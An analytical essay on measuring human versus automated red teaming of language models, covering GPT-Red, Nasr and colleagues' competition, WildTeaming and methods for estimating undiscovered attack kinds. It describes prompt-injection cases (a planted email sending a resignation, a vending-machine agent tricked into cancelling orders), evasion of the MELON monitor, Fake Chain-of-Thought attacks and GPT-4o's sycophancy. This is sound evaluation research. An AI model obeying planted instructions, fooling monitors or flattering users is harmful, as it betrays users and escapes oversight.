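*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. The data came from Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days.

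These percentages are shares of user-challenge pairs. A pair counts as a success if the user ever solves the challenge, however many attempts it takes. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

Of about 6,600 pairs, 347 involved automation. Mulla and colleagues counted all 347 as automated, although in 187 of them the user had also worked by hand. A user who failed with a script and then solved the challenge by typing would therefore count as a success for automation. The purely automated pairs succeeded 76.9% of the time and the mixed ones 63.1%. People may have switched methods when they were stuck, so the lower figure for mixed pairs doesn't show that combining the two methods is a bad idea.

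Users chose whether to automate. Those who did were probably better programmers and more determined to win. They also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 per session, compared with 8 in manual sessions. If every attempt independently had the average 1.97% chance of success, 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and 472 would almost always succeed. The actual gap in success rates between the two groups was only 22 percentage points. Either each scripted attempt was much weaker, or many of them were too alike to count as separate tries.

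Mulla and colleagues point out that people have more reason to automate a hard challenge than an easy one. But reweighting the manual success rates to match the mix of challenges that people automated gives about 48%, almost the same as the original 47.6%. This rough calculation, from rounded figures, suggests that the choice of challenges explains little of the gap. Differences between the users could still explain a lot of it.

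People who succeeded by hand were usually faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. Much of this is selection, since people have no reason to write a script for a challenge they have already solved quickly by hand. Manual solvers were also faster on a challenge called whatistheflag4, with a median of 3.9 minutes compared with 25.8. The figures for single challenges should be treated with caution, however, because Mulla and colleagues report that automation was twice as fast as manual work on a challenge called popcorn, but their table shows no manual solutions to it.

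The sorting of sessions into manual and automated was also imperfect. The first step labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests manual and those with more than 1,000 automated, and language models later judged many of the less obvious ones. A script that succeeded on its fifth attempt could easily have ended up in the manual group.

People chose the tactic for every script and decided what to vary. The study therefore compares people who used automation with people who didn't. Its results support giving human testers good tools, but they provide little evidence about how a search would perform without people.

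### Hundreds of contestants against one search

Nasr and colleagues ran a human competition and an evolutionary search that had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a model, a defence and a task for an AI agent. One run of the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, broke 20 of them (69%). Together, the contestants broke all 29. Only three contestants tried every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

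The same contest can therefore be read as either a clear win for people or nearly a draw. The best individual broke about two more scenarios than the search did, a difference small enough that another run could easily reverse it.

Pooling contestants makes a large difference even when most of them fail. Suppose 300 people try a scenario and six break it. A person picked at random has a 2% chance of being one of the six. For a random group, the chance of including at least one of them is

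1 − C(*m* − *s*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where *m* people tried the scenario, *s* of them succeeded, *k* is the size of the group, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A group of 50 has a 67% chance, and the full 300 are certain to include a success. "People can break this scenario" and "a person can break this scenario" are very different claims.

The search ran only once, without restarts. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a larger limit might not have helped much. Nasr and colleagues saw a lot of variation between runs and expect several independent runs to do significantly better. If a new run had a 20% chance of breaking each of the nine unbroken scenarios, ten runs would break about eight of them. Any scenarios that a new run had no chance of breaking would stay unbroken however often the search restarted. Human ideas would be most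 valuable for those scenarios, but a single run can't show which ones they are.

Nasr and colleagues also found that people needed fewer queries than the search, but they counted the whole group as successful if any one person succeeded within a given number of queries. Three hundred people with 50 queries each can send 15,000 in total, nearly 19 times the search's limit.

Some features of the contest probably held people back. Shorter attacks scored more, so contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes had a reason to keep trimming attacks that already worked. To score, they also had to get the agent to finish its user's original task, which the automated search didn't have to do. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live, but didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They chose how much effort to spend on each scenario, so a failure may mean only that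 someone gave up early.

### GPT-Red and the 13% figure

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its automated attacker, reports the largest advantage for automation. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of prompt injection scenarios and people succeeded in 13%. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains how the attacker works.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models learn by competing. In a typical round, the training system interrupts a defender during an ordinary task and lets GPT-Red rewrite one thing the defender is about to read, such as an email or a search result. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if that attack works within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original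 task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders, including its most robust earlier models, because in early experiments with only one defender the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

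*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that produced the human results. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use online tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack had to cause a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply.

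OpenAI built a copy of these scenarios and had GPT-Red write new attacks for them. The conditions on the two sides differed in several ways:

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Mixed experience | Large-scale training against OpenAI's earlier models |
| Attempts | Fewer against GPT-5.1 than against any other model | Repeated tests on the target before each final attack |
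| Time | GPT-5.1 available only in the last of three waves | Until GPT-Red was satisfied or ran out of time |
| Information | The whole conversation so far and the exact action to cause | Usually the user's latest message and the text to replace |
| Feedback | The agent's response, plus judges' scores on request | Judges' signals, sometimes the agent's full run, and often the probabilities of its tokens |
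| Incentive | A share of $40,000 in prizes | A reward for successful attacks during training |

GPT-Red's column describes its usual set-up, which may differ in detail from the one in this test.

The announcement presents the 13% as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate. The two measures can be very different. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but people together broke 13 of its 37 scored scenarios, or 35%.

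Something similar probably happened with GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of successful attacks, with at most nine per scenario against any one model. It includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about a third. Because GPT-5.1 joined late, people couldn't attack it in every scenario, so they broke an even larger share of those they could try. The 13% is probably an average over human attacks. It can't be the share of scenarios that people collectively broke, unless OpenAI's copy used a very different set.

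GPT-5.5's result fits this reading. It did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack and couldn't test it first. A skilled person who can watch the agent respond and try again should usually beat an untested first draft, so 13% probably reflects typical contestants more than the best ones. Effort was also very uneven, with the 50 most active people accounting for about 88% of the activity and a single contestant writing all 63 attacks in a family that worked in 21 scenarios.

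GPT-Red's lead over a typical human attack is too large for these doubts to erase, but its lead over people as a group could be much smaller. The result also can't show how much of the lead came from training, because GPT-5.5 improved considerably without extra training once it could test its attacks on the target, though GPT-Red still did better. In a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, with three runs per attacker, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks and then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress.

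Some of GPT-Red's attacks also work outside a benchmark. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the company replayed human attacks from the competition against the new model, none worked, though the scoring system wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, succeeded in under 4% of attempts. This difference is a good reason not to rely on a fixed set of old human attacks. The replay doesn't show how well people would do against GPT-5.6, because they had no chance to adapt their attacks.

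Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, but they don't report a measured weakness in these areas. Their paper even includes an image attack, a forged coffee-shop receipt containing a malicious web address. The competition allowed only single-turn attacks, though, so the 84% doesn't cover the long conversations in which Li and colleagues' red teamers did well. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red missed.

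More recent data could support a better comparison. The same competition ran several more times between early 2026 and August. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, includes results from both this human competition and Shade, an automated attacker from the competition's organiser, Gray Swan. But scores from two separate tests of one model can't be used to rank the attackers unless both faced the same scenarios with known budgets.

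### Advantages that came with winning

In each of the four comparisons, the winning side had a practical advantage that had little to do with being human or automated.

| Comparison | Human side | Automated side | Winner's extra advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three experts, 30 minutes each | Six older attacks at default settings | People could use many turns |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users who typed their attacks | Users who ran scripts, at least part of the time | Scripts made about 60 times as many attempts per session |
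| Nasr and colleagues | Hundreds of contestants | One search run per scenario | People had many independent tries |
| OpenAI | Contestants, probably averaged over their attacks | One trained attacker | GPT-Red had trained against related models and got richer feedback |

The kind of task probably matters as well. Li and colleagues mostly tested attempts to elicit harmful text, while the other three comparisons mainly tested attempts to extract secrets or trigger agent actions, where success is easier to score. Easy scoring helps automated attackers, so results from those three may not carry over to jailbreaks.

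The attackers in all four comparisons also had assigned goals. A contestant who noticed a harmful action that no scenario covered would have earned nothing for it. Deciding what could go wrong is one of the main things people contribute to a search, and none of these comparisons measured it.

### What a fair test would need

A better experiment would begin with scenarios that neither side had seen and one fixed version of the target model. With only 29 scenarios, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so a six-point lead is weak evidence that one side is better. If one side's true rate were 70% and the other's 80%, separate samples of about 290 scenarios each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both sides the same scenarios would normally reduce the number needed.

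Human and automated attackers should have the same information about the target, the same feedback and the same number of turns. If the program can read token probabilities, people should have a tool that displays them, or the program should not use them. Both should also attack the target under the same settings. For example, the competition ran GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning off, and turning it on could make the model easier or harder to attack.

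Researchers should randomly assign people to scenarios and to working either by hand or with automated tools. This would separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the people who choose them. Researchers should also pay participants for breaking new scenarios, on the condition that they put a minimum effort into each one, because a prize for the shortest attack encourages people to spend time on scenarios they have already broken.

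No single budget is fair to both human and automated attackers. A limit on queries favours people, who think between attempts, while a limit on hours favours a program that can run hundreds of attempts at once. Experiments should therefore report success against queries, working hours and money separately. The money should include wages, computing costs, the time engineers spend setting up the search, and a share of the attacker's training cost. Prize money is a poor measure of labour costs because it leaves out unpaid time. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, it came to less than $5 per successful attack.

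A program like GPT-Red makes the training cost especially hard to divide among tests. If OpenAI uses it once, the training cost outweighs all the others. If the company uses it on every new model, the training cost per test could be small. Researchers could give the result with and without training costs, and state how many tests they expect to spread those costs over. The same should apply to the time people spend learning to red-team.

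Several people should work independently on every scenario, and the automated search should run several times from scratch. Researchers can then use the formula for random groups to estimate how many scenarios one, five or 50 people would break, and do the same for search runs. This would put Nasr and colleagues' pooled and individual results on one curve.

For a team deciding whether to hire human attackers, the most useful number is how many failures only people find. Overall success rates don't show this. If an automated attacker breaks 84% of scenarios and people break 13%, together they could break anywhere from 84%, if people break only scenarios the program also breaks, to 97%, if the program misses every scenario people break. Even knowing exactly which scenarios each broke wouldn't show whether their attacks differed in kind.

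A count of the failures that people find and an automated search misses needs a control, because a second search run would also find some failures that the first missed. Suppose one run breaks 80 of 100 scenarios, two runs together break 88, and one run plus a human team breaks 91. The team added 11 scenarios to the first run, but only three more than the second run did. If the team cost much more than the second run, the extra money paid for only those three scenarios.

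The experiment could also test human attacks as seeds for automated search. After the separate runs, two searches would tackle new scenarios, one starting from a sample of the human attacks and the other from the same number of automated ones. GPT-Red would be a good system for this test because Wallace and colleagues found that it responds well to a few examples or general advice about tactics.

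## Measuring how far human and automated attacks overlap

A team that wants to know how far human and automated attacks overlap has to decide what makes two attacks different, because people and a program can break the same scenario with unrelated ideas or different scenarios with the same idea.

### Four ways for attacks to differ

Attacks can differ in wording, meaning, tactic and the failure they cause. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has instructions to keep four things private: the secret ingredient in the soup, next week's discount code, the cook's phone number and the name of a supplier. Four testers each write four requests.

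| Requests | Wording | Meaning | Tactic | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question about the ingredient, phrased in four ways | Varied | Same | Same | Same |
| Role-plays about the ingredient, set on a ship, in a school, in a hospital and on the Moon | Varied | Varied | Same | Same |
| A role-play, a translation request, a spelling game and a false claim to own the restaurant, all to get the ingredient | Varied | Varied | Varied | Same |
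| One role-play, reused word for word to ask for each of the four secrets | Nearly the same | Partly varied | Same | Varied |

A measure of wording would rank the reused role-play last, even though it is the only set that could expose more than one leak. The four plain questions would score well, but the developer would learn little from the last three.

Researchers can compare the wording of two prompts by counting the runs of words they share. To compare meaning, they usually use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from each text. Texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To compare tactics, a person or a model has to label each attack. To compare failures, the judge has to record what the target did as well as whether it broke a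 rule.

### How varied human attacks are

Published human jailbreaks can be repetitive. Role-play accounts for 33 of the 64 human templates that Xu, Roslan and colleagues used for NeuronFuzz. The team uses five categories, and two templates picked at random fall into the same one about a third of the time. If the categories were equally common, this would happen about 19% of the time.

People share and copy the jailbreaks that work, so a public collection probably understates the range of what they write. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead used records of ordinary chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack the model. The researchers took messages from conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, and kept those that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these messages and identified 35 tactics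 by hand. GPT-4 then labelled the full set, defining any tactic that wasn't already on the list, and the researchers grouped tactics whose definitions had similar embeddings.

They ended up with 105,438 uses of a tactic in 5,688 groups, including some that earlier catalogues had missed, such as disguising harm as humour. They labelled other collections in the same way:

| Source | Prompts | Groups of tactics |
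|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user chats | 16,854 | 5,688 |
| DAN, jailbreaks that people shared online | 666 | 510 |
| TrustLLM, jailbreak templates | 1,400 | 280 |
| PAIR, written by a model | 400 | 162 |
| TAP, written by a model | 398 | 149 |
| PAP, written by a model from human persuasion techniques | 398 | 118 |

Much of the chats' lead comes from their size, since there were 42 times as many chat messages as PAIR prompts. The DAN collection is a fairer comparison. Its 666 prompts contained 510 groups. If PAIR had kept producing new tactics at the same rate, 666 of its prompts would have contained about 270 groups, and probably fewer because repeats become more common as a collection grows. This is decent evidence that people used a wider range of tactics than the automated attackers of 2023, although the TrustLLM templates contained fewer groups per prompt than PAIR's did.

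The figure of 5,688 depends on how the attacks were grouped, so it shouldn't be read as the number of ideas people have had. Xu, Roslan and colleagues sorted human jailbreaks into five categories, while Jiang and colleagues found 35 by hand and thousands using GPT-4 and a similarity threshold. A stricter or looser threshold would have given a different number. To measure overlap, a team would have to label human and automated attacks with the same list, preferably without the labeller knowing which were which. Jiang and colleagues came close to this, but they reported how many tactics each collection contains, not how many any two collections share.

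### When measures of variety disagree

Jiang and colleagues also used the human tactics to attack models. Their system picks a few tactics at random, asks a language model to rewrite a harmful request with them, and discards drafts that have drifted off the subject or become harmless. They compared it with PAIR and with AutoDAN, an evolutionary search that starts from human-written jailbreaks. These are the results on Vicuna-7B:

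| Method | Requests broken at least once | Score for finding several different attacks | Average similarity of successful attacks | Groups of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 0.527 | 55 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 0.530 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 0.969 | 36 |

The score for several attacks is the average of the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five sufficiently different attacks on the same request within 30 tries. A method that always finds one attack but never a second would score 20%, which is roughly what AutoDAN scored.

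WildTeaming and PAIR have nearly the same average similarity score, although WildTeaming's attacks used twice as many tactics. One reason may be that the average covers attacks on many unrelated requests, and the different subjects make any method's attacks look varied. AutoDAN's attacks are nearly copies of one another, yet they contained more tactics than PAIR's, probably because each long prompt combines several. PAIR therefore ranks as more diverse than AutoDAN by average similarity, but less diverse by number of tactics.

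WildTeaming beat PAIR at finding several attacks by 15 points on GPT-4 but by only about five on GPT-3.5. The human tactics seem to have added variety without reducing success. But the comparison didn't test an attacker that sampled from a list of tactics written by a language model, so part of the gain could come from sampling at random from a long list, whoever wrote it.

### Old seeds and filters

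Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, reached a less favourable conclusion about human seeds. They ran 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, then repeated them with eight defences. Attacks that started from human-written jailbreaks often succeeded on undefended models, but their prompts resembled one another and the defences stopped nearly all of them. LAA, which modifies a hand-made template by random search, succeeded 87% of the time on average without defences, but a filter called PromptGuard reduced that to zero. PAIR and TAP, which need no initial jailbreak, still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences switched on.

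However, even a prompt from a varied set can be easy to filter if it is familiar. Nasr and colleagues note that filters like PromptGuard learn from known jailbreaks, so a prompt adapted from a published template is more likely to be caught. Chu and colleagues tested three purely human attacks, which were the most popular prompts on one website. One worked on 99% of questions for Vicuna and on none for Llama 3.

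People writing new attacks did better against such a filter. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, contestants attacked six model set-ups protected by PromptGuard 2, and between 1% and 24% of their submissions worked, depending on the model. Those were prompt injections, so the rates aren't comparable with Chu and colleagues', but they suggest that the seeded jailbreaks were weak more because they were old and well known than because people wrote them.

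### Paying an attacker to vary its tactics

Automated attackers repeat themselves partly because their designers reward only success. Once an attacker trained by reinforcement learning has found one working prompt, it gets no extra reward for finding a different one. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward to address this.

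They first gave the attacker a different goal for each attack, along with a test for whether the target had met it. For jailbreaks, they took these goals from prompts by human red teamers. They then had the attacker make several attempts in a row, and rewarded each later attempt for succeeding and for differing from the earlier ones. To reward new tactics and not just new subjects, they removed from each attack's embedding the part that reflected its goal. The reward for variety was

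1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt),

calculated on what remained, which the team calls style. They also penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look varied by adding irrelevant text.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the table gives averages over three training runs for each trained attacker. A higher style score means more variety.

| Attacker | Style diversity | Success rate |
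|---|---|---|
| Given an example but no training | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on success alone | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches | 0.21 | 69% |
| Trained with varied goals and examples | 0.31 | 89% |
| Also rewarded for differing from its earlier attempts | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with only style counted | 0.48 | 79% |

Compared with training on success alone, the full method raised style diversity nearly tenfold but lowered success by 17 points. The gain was much less certain for prompt injection. Style diversity there was 0.62 with the full method and 0.56 with varied goals and examples, but the 0.56 figure varied by about 0.15 between training runs.

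The style score may also exaggerate the improvement, because the full method trained its attacker to increase that score. When Beutel and colleagues read the attacks, those from the attacker penalised for resembling earlier batches looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", although they had scored as varied.

The jailbreaks may also have varied less in the failures they caused. A success in the table means that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the response, regardless of the attacker's goal. When the researchers checked for the assigned goal, the attackers with rewards for variety had met it only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the simpler attacker trained with varied goals and examples. They had apparently learned to cause whatever violation was easiest, which measuring tactics alone would not have shown.

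Even so, the experiment is good evidence that repetition is not a fixed weakness of automated search. Before hiring people to add variety, a team should check whether the reward used in its automated search discourages variety.

### What counts as a new attack

Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search tried encodings, many languages, different file formats and disguises such as fake system logs. "At a glance", they noticed no completely new strategy among the results. They counted a strategy as new only if it didn't already exist anywhere in the literature or on the internet, and most of the contestants' attacks would probably have failed that test too.

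The same search did adapt an old idea to a new defence, MELON. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a request to summarise what its tools returned, and flags a possible injection if the agent takes the same action in both runs. When the researchers gave the search full details of MELON, it soon found injections that told the agent to act differently if it was summarising. On one model, the success rate was 76% without those details and 95% with them. Although conditional instructions were already familiar, MELON's designers would have had good reason to treat this attack as new.

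OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an automated attacker trained against the agent in its Atlas browser found strategies that had appeared neither in the company's human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. One new class of attack led to a security update. After each test, the attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outside users.

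The post gives no count of the new strategies, no size for the human campaign and no rule for deciding when two strategies are the same. In its one detailed example, a planted email gets the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. This is better evidence of a new outcome than of a new tactic, because hiding an instruction in an email is the standard form of prompt injection.

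OpenAI reported in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that an early version of the attacker had found a "novel class" of prompt injection called Fake Chain-of-Thought. These attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If they imitate the model's own reasoning, as the name suggests, they closely resemble the fake completions that Nasr and colleagues had listed as a familiar disguise, in which an attacker forges part of the model's output. Whether they count as new depends on whether forged reasoning is treated as a separate tactic from forged answers. The high success rate on GPT-5.1 suggests that the distinction mattered in practice, because whatever defenses OpenAI had built against older attacks rarely stopped this one.

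A claim that an attack is new needs to state what the attack was compared with and at what level of detail. The attack can be new to one company's testers, to the published literature or to everything in the attacking model's training data. No one outside an AI lab can check whether it is new to the training data.

A developer could sometimes test whether an attack is new by training a copy of the model to resist the known attacks, then trying the new attack on that copy. Klees and colleagues counted software bugs in a similar way, by the fixes they needed. The developer should also try reworded versions of the known attacks on the copy. If those still work, the training was too narrow for the test to be informative. If they fail and the new attack succeeds, it probably exploits a different weakness.

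### Estimating how many kinds nobody has found

Once a team has labelled its successful attacks by kind, it can estimate how many kinds it hasn't seen. In *STADS*, Böhme borrows the method from ecologists, who catch insects in a forest, identify their species and estimate how many species they missed. In fuzzing, each generated input corresponds to a caught insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program. The central assumption is that nearly all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare ones. If many species have been seen only once, many more probably remain undiscovered.

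Suppose a search has produced 200 successful jailbreaks, and a labeller sorts them into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, six appear twice and the rest appear more often. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next success will be of a new kind:

*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 200 = 6%,

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the number of successes. To see why this works, imagine removing each of the 200 successes in turn and asking whether the other 199 include its kind. For 12 of them, the answer is no.

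At 6%, the team should expect its next new kind after about 17 more successes. An estimate called Chao1 also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen twice, to estimate the total:

30 + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 30 + 144 / 12 = 42.

So about 12 kinds are still missing. If they share the 6% equally, each new success has a 0.5% chance of being a particular missing kind, and the team would need about 600 more successes for a 95% chance of seeing that kind.

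Chao1 gives a lower bound on the total number of tactics. It estimates that total accurately only if the rarest tactics are about equally rare, and some are surely much rarer than others.

Böhme tried the estimates on a week-long run of AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice, so the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. Chao1 is supposed to give a lower bound, but at 12 hours it was too high, probably because AFL was still changing what it mutated. By 24 hours the estimate was much closer. AFL's ordinary display was a worse guide, because it showed that the last new path had been found 31 seconds earlier, even though the average wait for one had grown to about 15 minutes.

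The method needs some changes for jailbreak search. A search that mutates its own successes will produce similar attacks, which aren't independent draws. Counting one success from each separate run would help. Many attacks also combine tactics, and prompts in Jiang and colleagues' chats average more than six. For such cases, Böhme describes a second version of the model that lets one input belong to several species. The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. For programs that behave randomly, Böhme suggests treating the random choices as part of the input, and a tester could do the same with a language model's sampling.

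A few labelling errors can change the estimates a lot, because the estimates depend heavily on kinds seen only once. Suppose three of the 12 one-off kinds are really odd wordings of common ones. Correcting those three labels out of 200 lowers the chance of a new kind from 6% to 4.5%, and the Chao1 total from 42 to about 34.

### Why a plateau can mislead

Böhme's estimates apply only to what a particular fuzzer can generate. Ecologists have the same problem with light traps, which never catch insects that ignore light, however long the traps are left out.

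If the search continues to 2,000 successes and every kind of attack found so far has appeared at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That is a reasonable prediction for the next success from that search. But if one in a million of the search's successes is a kind of attack that needs a long conversation, that kind had only about a 0.2% chance of appearing among the 2,000, whereas a person who prefers long conversations might try it on the first day.

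A search can therefore plateau while an attacker using different methods could still find many more successful attacks. More successes from the same search would hardly change the estimate. Results from a second attacker using different methods would provide a better check.

### Estimating from two lists

Ecologists also estimate the size of a population by catching animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two lists of attacks. Suppose people find 30 kinds, a search finds 40, and 20 kinds are on both lists. People found half of the search's 40 kinds. If they also found half of all kinds, their 30 must be half of the total:

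30 × 40 / 20 = 60.

Together they have found 50 kinds, so about ten are missing.

The calculation assumes that a kind of attack on one list is no more likely than any other kind to appear on the second list. This is doubtful because attacker models learn from text that includes published human jailbreaks, and human testers read the same material. Both will tend to find the well-known tactics, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

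The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, of which 25 are well known and 75 are obscure. People find 20 of the well-known kinds and 10 of the obscure ones, while the search finds 22 and 18. If the two work independently within each group, they should share about 17.6 well-known kinds and 2.4 obscure ones, or 20 in all. These are the same totals as before, so the formula still gives 60. Together, the two lists contain 50 kinds, which is five-sixths of the estimate but half of the true number.

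Separating published tactics from unpublished ones before doing the calculation would remove much of this error, but it leaves very small counts. In the example, the estimate for the obscure kinds would be 90 if the lists shared two of them and 60 if they shared three. A team would need far more than 30 or 40 kinds on each list to get a useful answer. Separating the tactics also can't correct for other reasons both sides find the same kinds, such as some weaknesses being easy for anyone to exploit.

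Other problems push the estimate up. If people concentrate on conversations while the search concentrates on encoded text, the overlap will be small and the formula will overestimate the total. The same happens if two labellers give the same tactic different names. When automated attackers have learned from human examples, that shared knowledge probably affects the estimate more than these problems do, but a team could test this by comparing other pairs of lists.

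A study could have two human groups work separately and run two different automated attackers. Suppose each human group finds 30 kinds of attack. If the groups share only 12 kinds, but the first group shares 20 with an automated attacker, then that attacker resembles the first group more than the second group does, and hiring more people might add as much variety as changing the automated search. If the human groups share 27 kinds, the smaller overlap of 20 with the automated attacker would be evidence of a real difference between human and automated attacks.

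## Deciding what counts as a failure

A jailbreak search can only find what its judge counts as a failure. The restaurant chatbot has four secrets to keep, and its judge checks each response for those secrets. During the search, the chatbot tells a customer with a nut allergy that the soup is safe, although it contains almonds. The response reveals no secret, so the search discards the prompt instead of building on it. If someone adds a rule about allergies to the judge, the same search from the same seeds can find this failure. The team might also find it in the saved responses without sending another query.

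The new rule enlarges *B*, the set of behaviours that count as failures, so a person can help a search find more failures without writing any attacks.

### New routes and new kinds of failure

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, separate hazards from attacks. A hazard is a harmful outcome, such as help with building a weapon, and an attack is a way of bringing it about. A new hazard is therefore a new kind of failure, while a new attack may only be another way to produce a known one. When Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 shared scenarios, the organisers had fixed every goal in advance, so both sides could find new attacks but not new hazards.

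*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each from OpenAI's work with outside testers. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI already wanted to prevent such pictures, so this was a new route to a known failure. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which OpenAI had no test for.

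Researchers define a successful jailbreak differently, which is partly why Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. The same search could have a high success rate under the first definition and a low one under the third.

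### Failures found before there was a test

GPT-4o imitated voices unintentionally, without anyone attacking it. A judge that read only transcripts would probably have missed this, because the words could be harmless. After testers reported this, OpenAI built an evaluation that detects when the model's voice departs from the preset one. An automated search could use that evaluation as its judge.

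Ahmad and colleagues report that after a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI checks which findings its existing policies cover. If no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They also turn some findings into repeatable tests, so one person's discovery can improve later searches. For DALL-E 3, they used testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write similar ones, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request.

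These examples show that people can find new kinds of failure, but not how often they do. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many of the testers' findings were new, or what an automated audit of the same models would have found.

People can notice a problem without it being counted as a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had no pre-release test for this behaviour. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

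The testers were right to be uneasy, but their concerns were vague. Some worried mainly about tone and style, and they hadn't been asked to check for sycophancy. An automated search can't use a tester's sense that something is off until someone turns it into a rule. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to delaying a launch over this kind of problem, even if the evidence is only qualitative.

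OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words, and the check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Counting a word is easy, and the researcher's contribution was choosing which word to count. Codex, a coding agent, later helped trace the habit to a reward used in training the model's "Nerdy" personality.

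None of these three behaviours is a jailbreak, so a jailbreak judge would not have flagged them. In each case, someone's suspicion proved right. OpenAI doesn't report how many other suspicions were unconfirmed, a figure that would affect how much weight a team should give to its next suspicion.

### What a search can learn from its score

Once people have defined a failure, the search needs a way to measure whether its attempts are getting closer to one. A yes-or-no judge gives every attempt before the first success the same verdict, so it can't show that progress.

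Nasr and colleagues considered scoring attempts by the probabilities that the target assigned to particular outputs, but didn't find this useful for their evolutionary search. The search instead used grades from 1 to 10 and kept written feedback, such as the target's response. Grades let the search compare prompts, and the text can show what stopped one from working. For example, if an agent accepted a planted instruction but asked its user for confirmation, the model writing the next attack could try to avoid that step.

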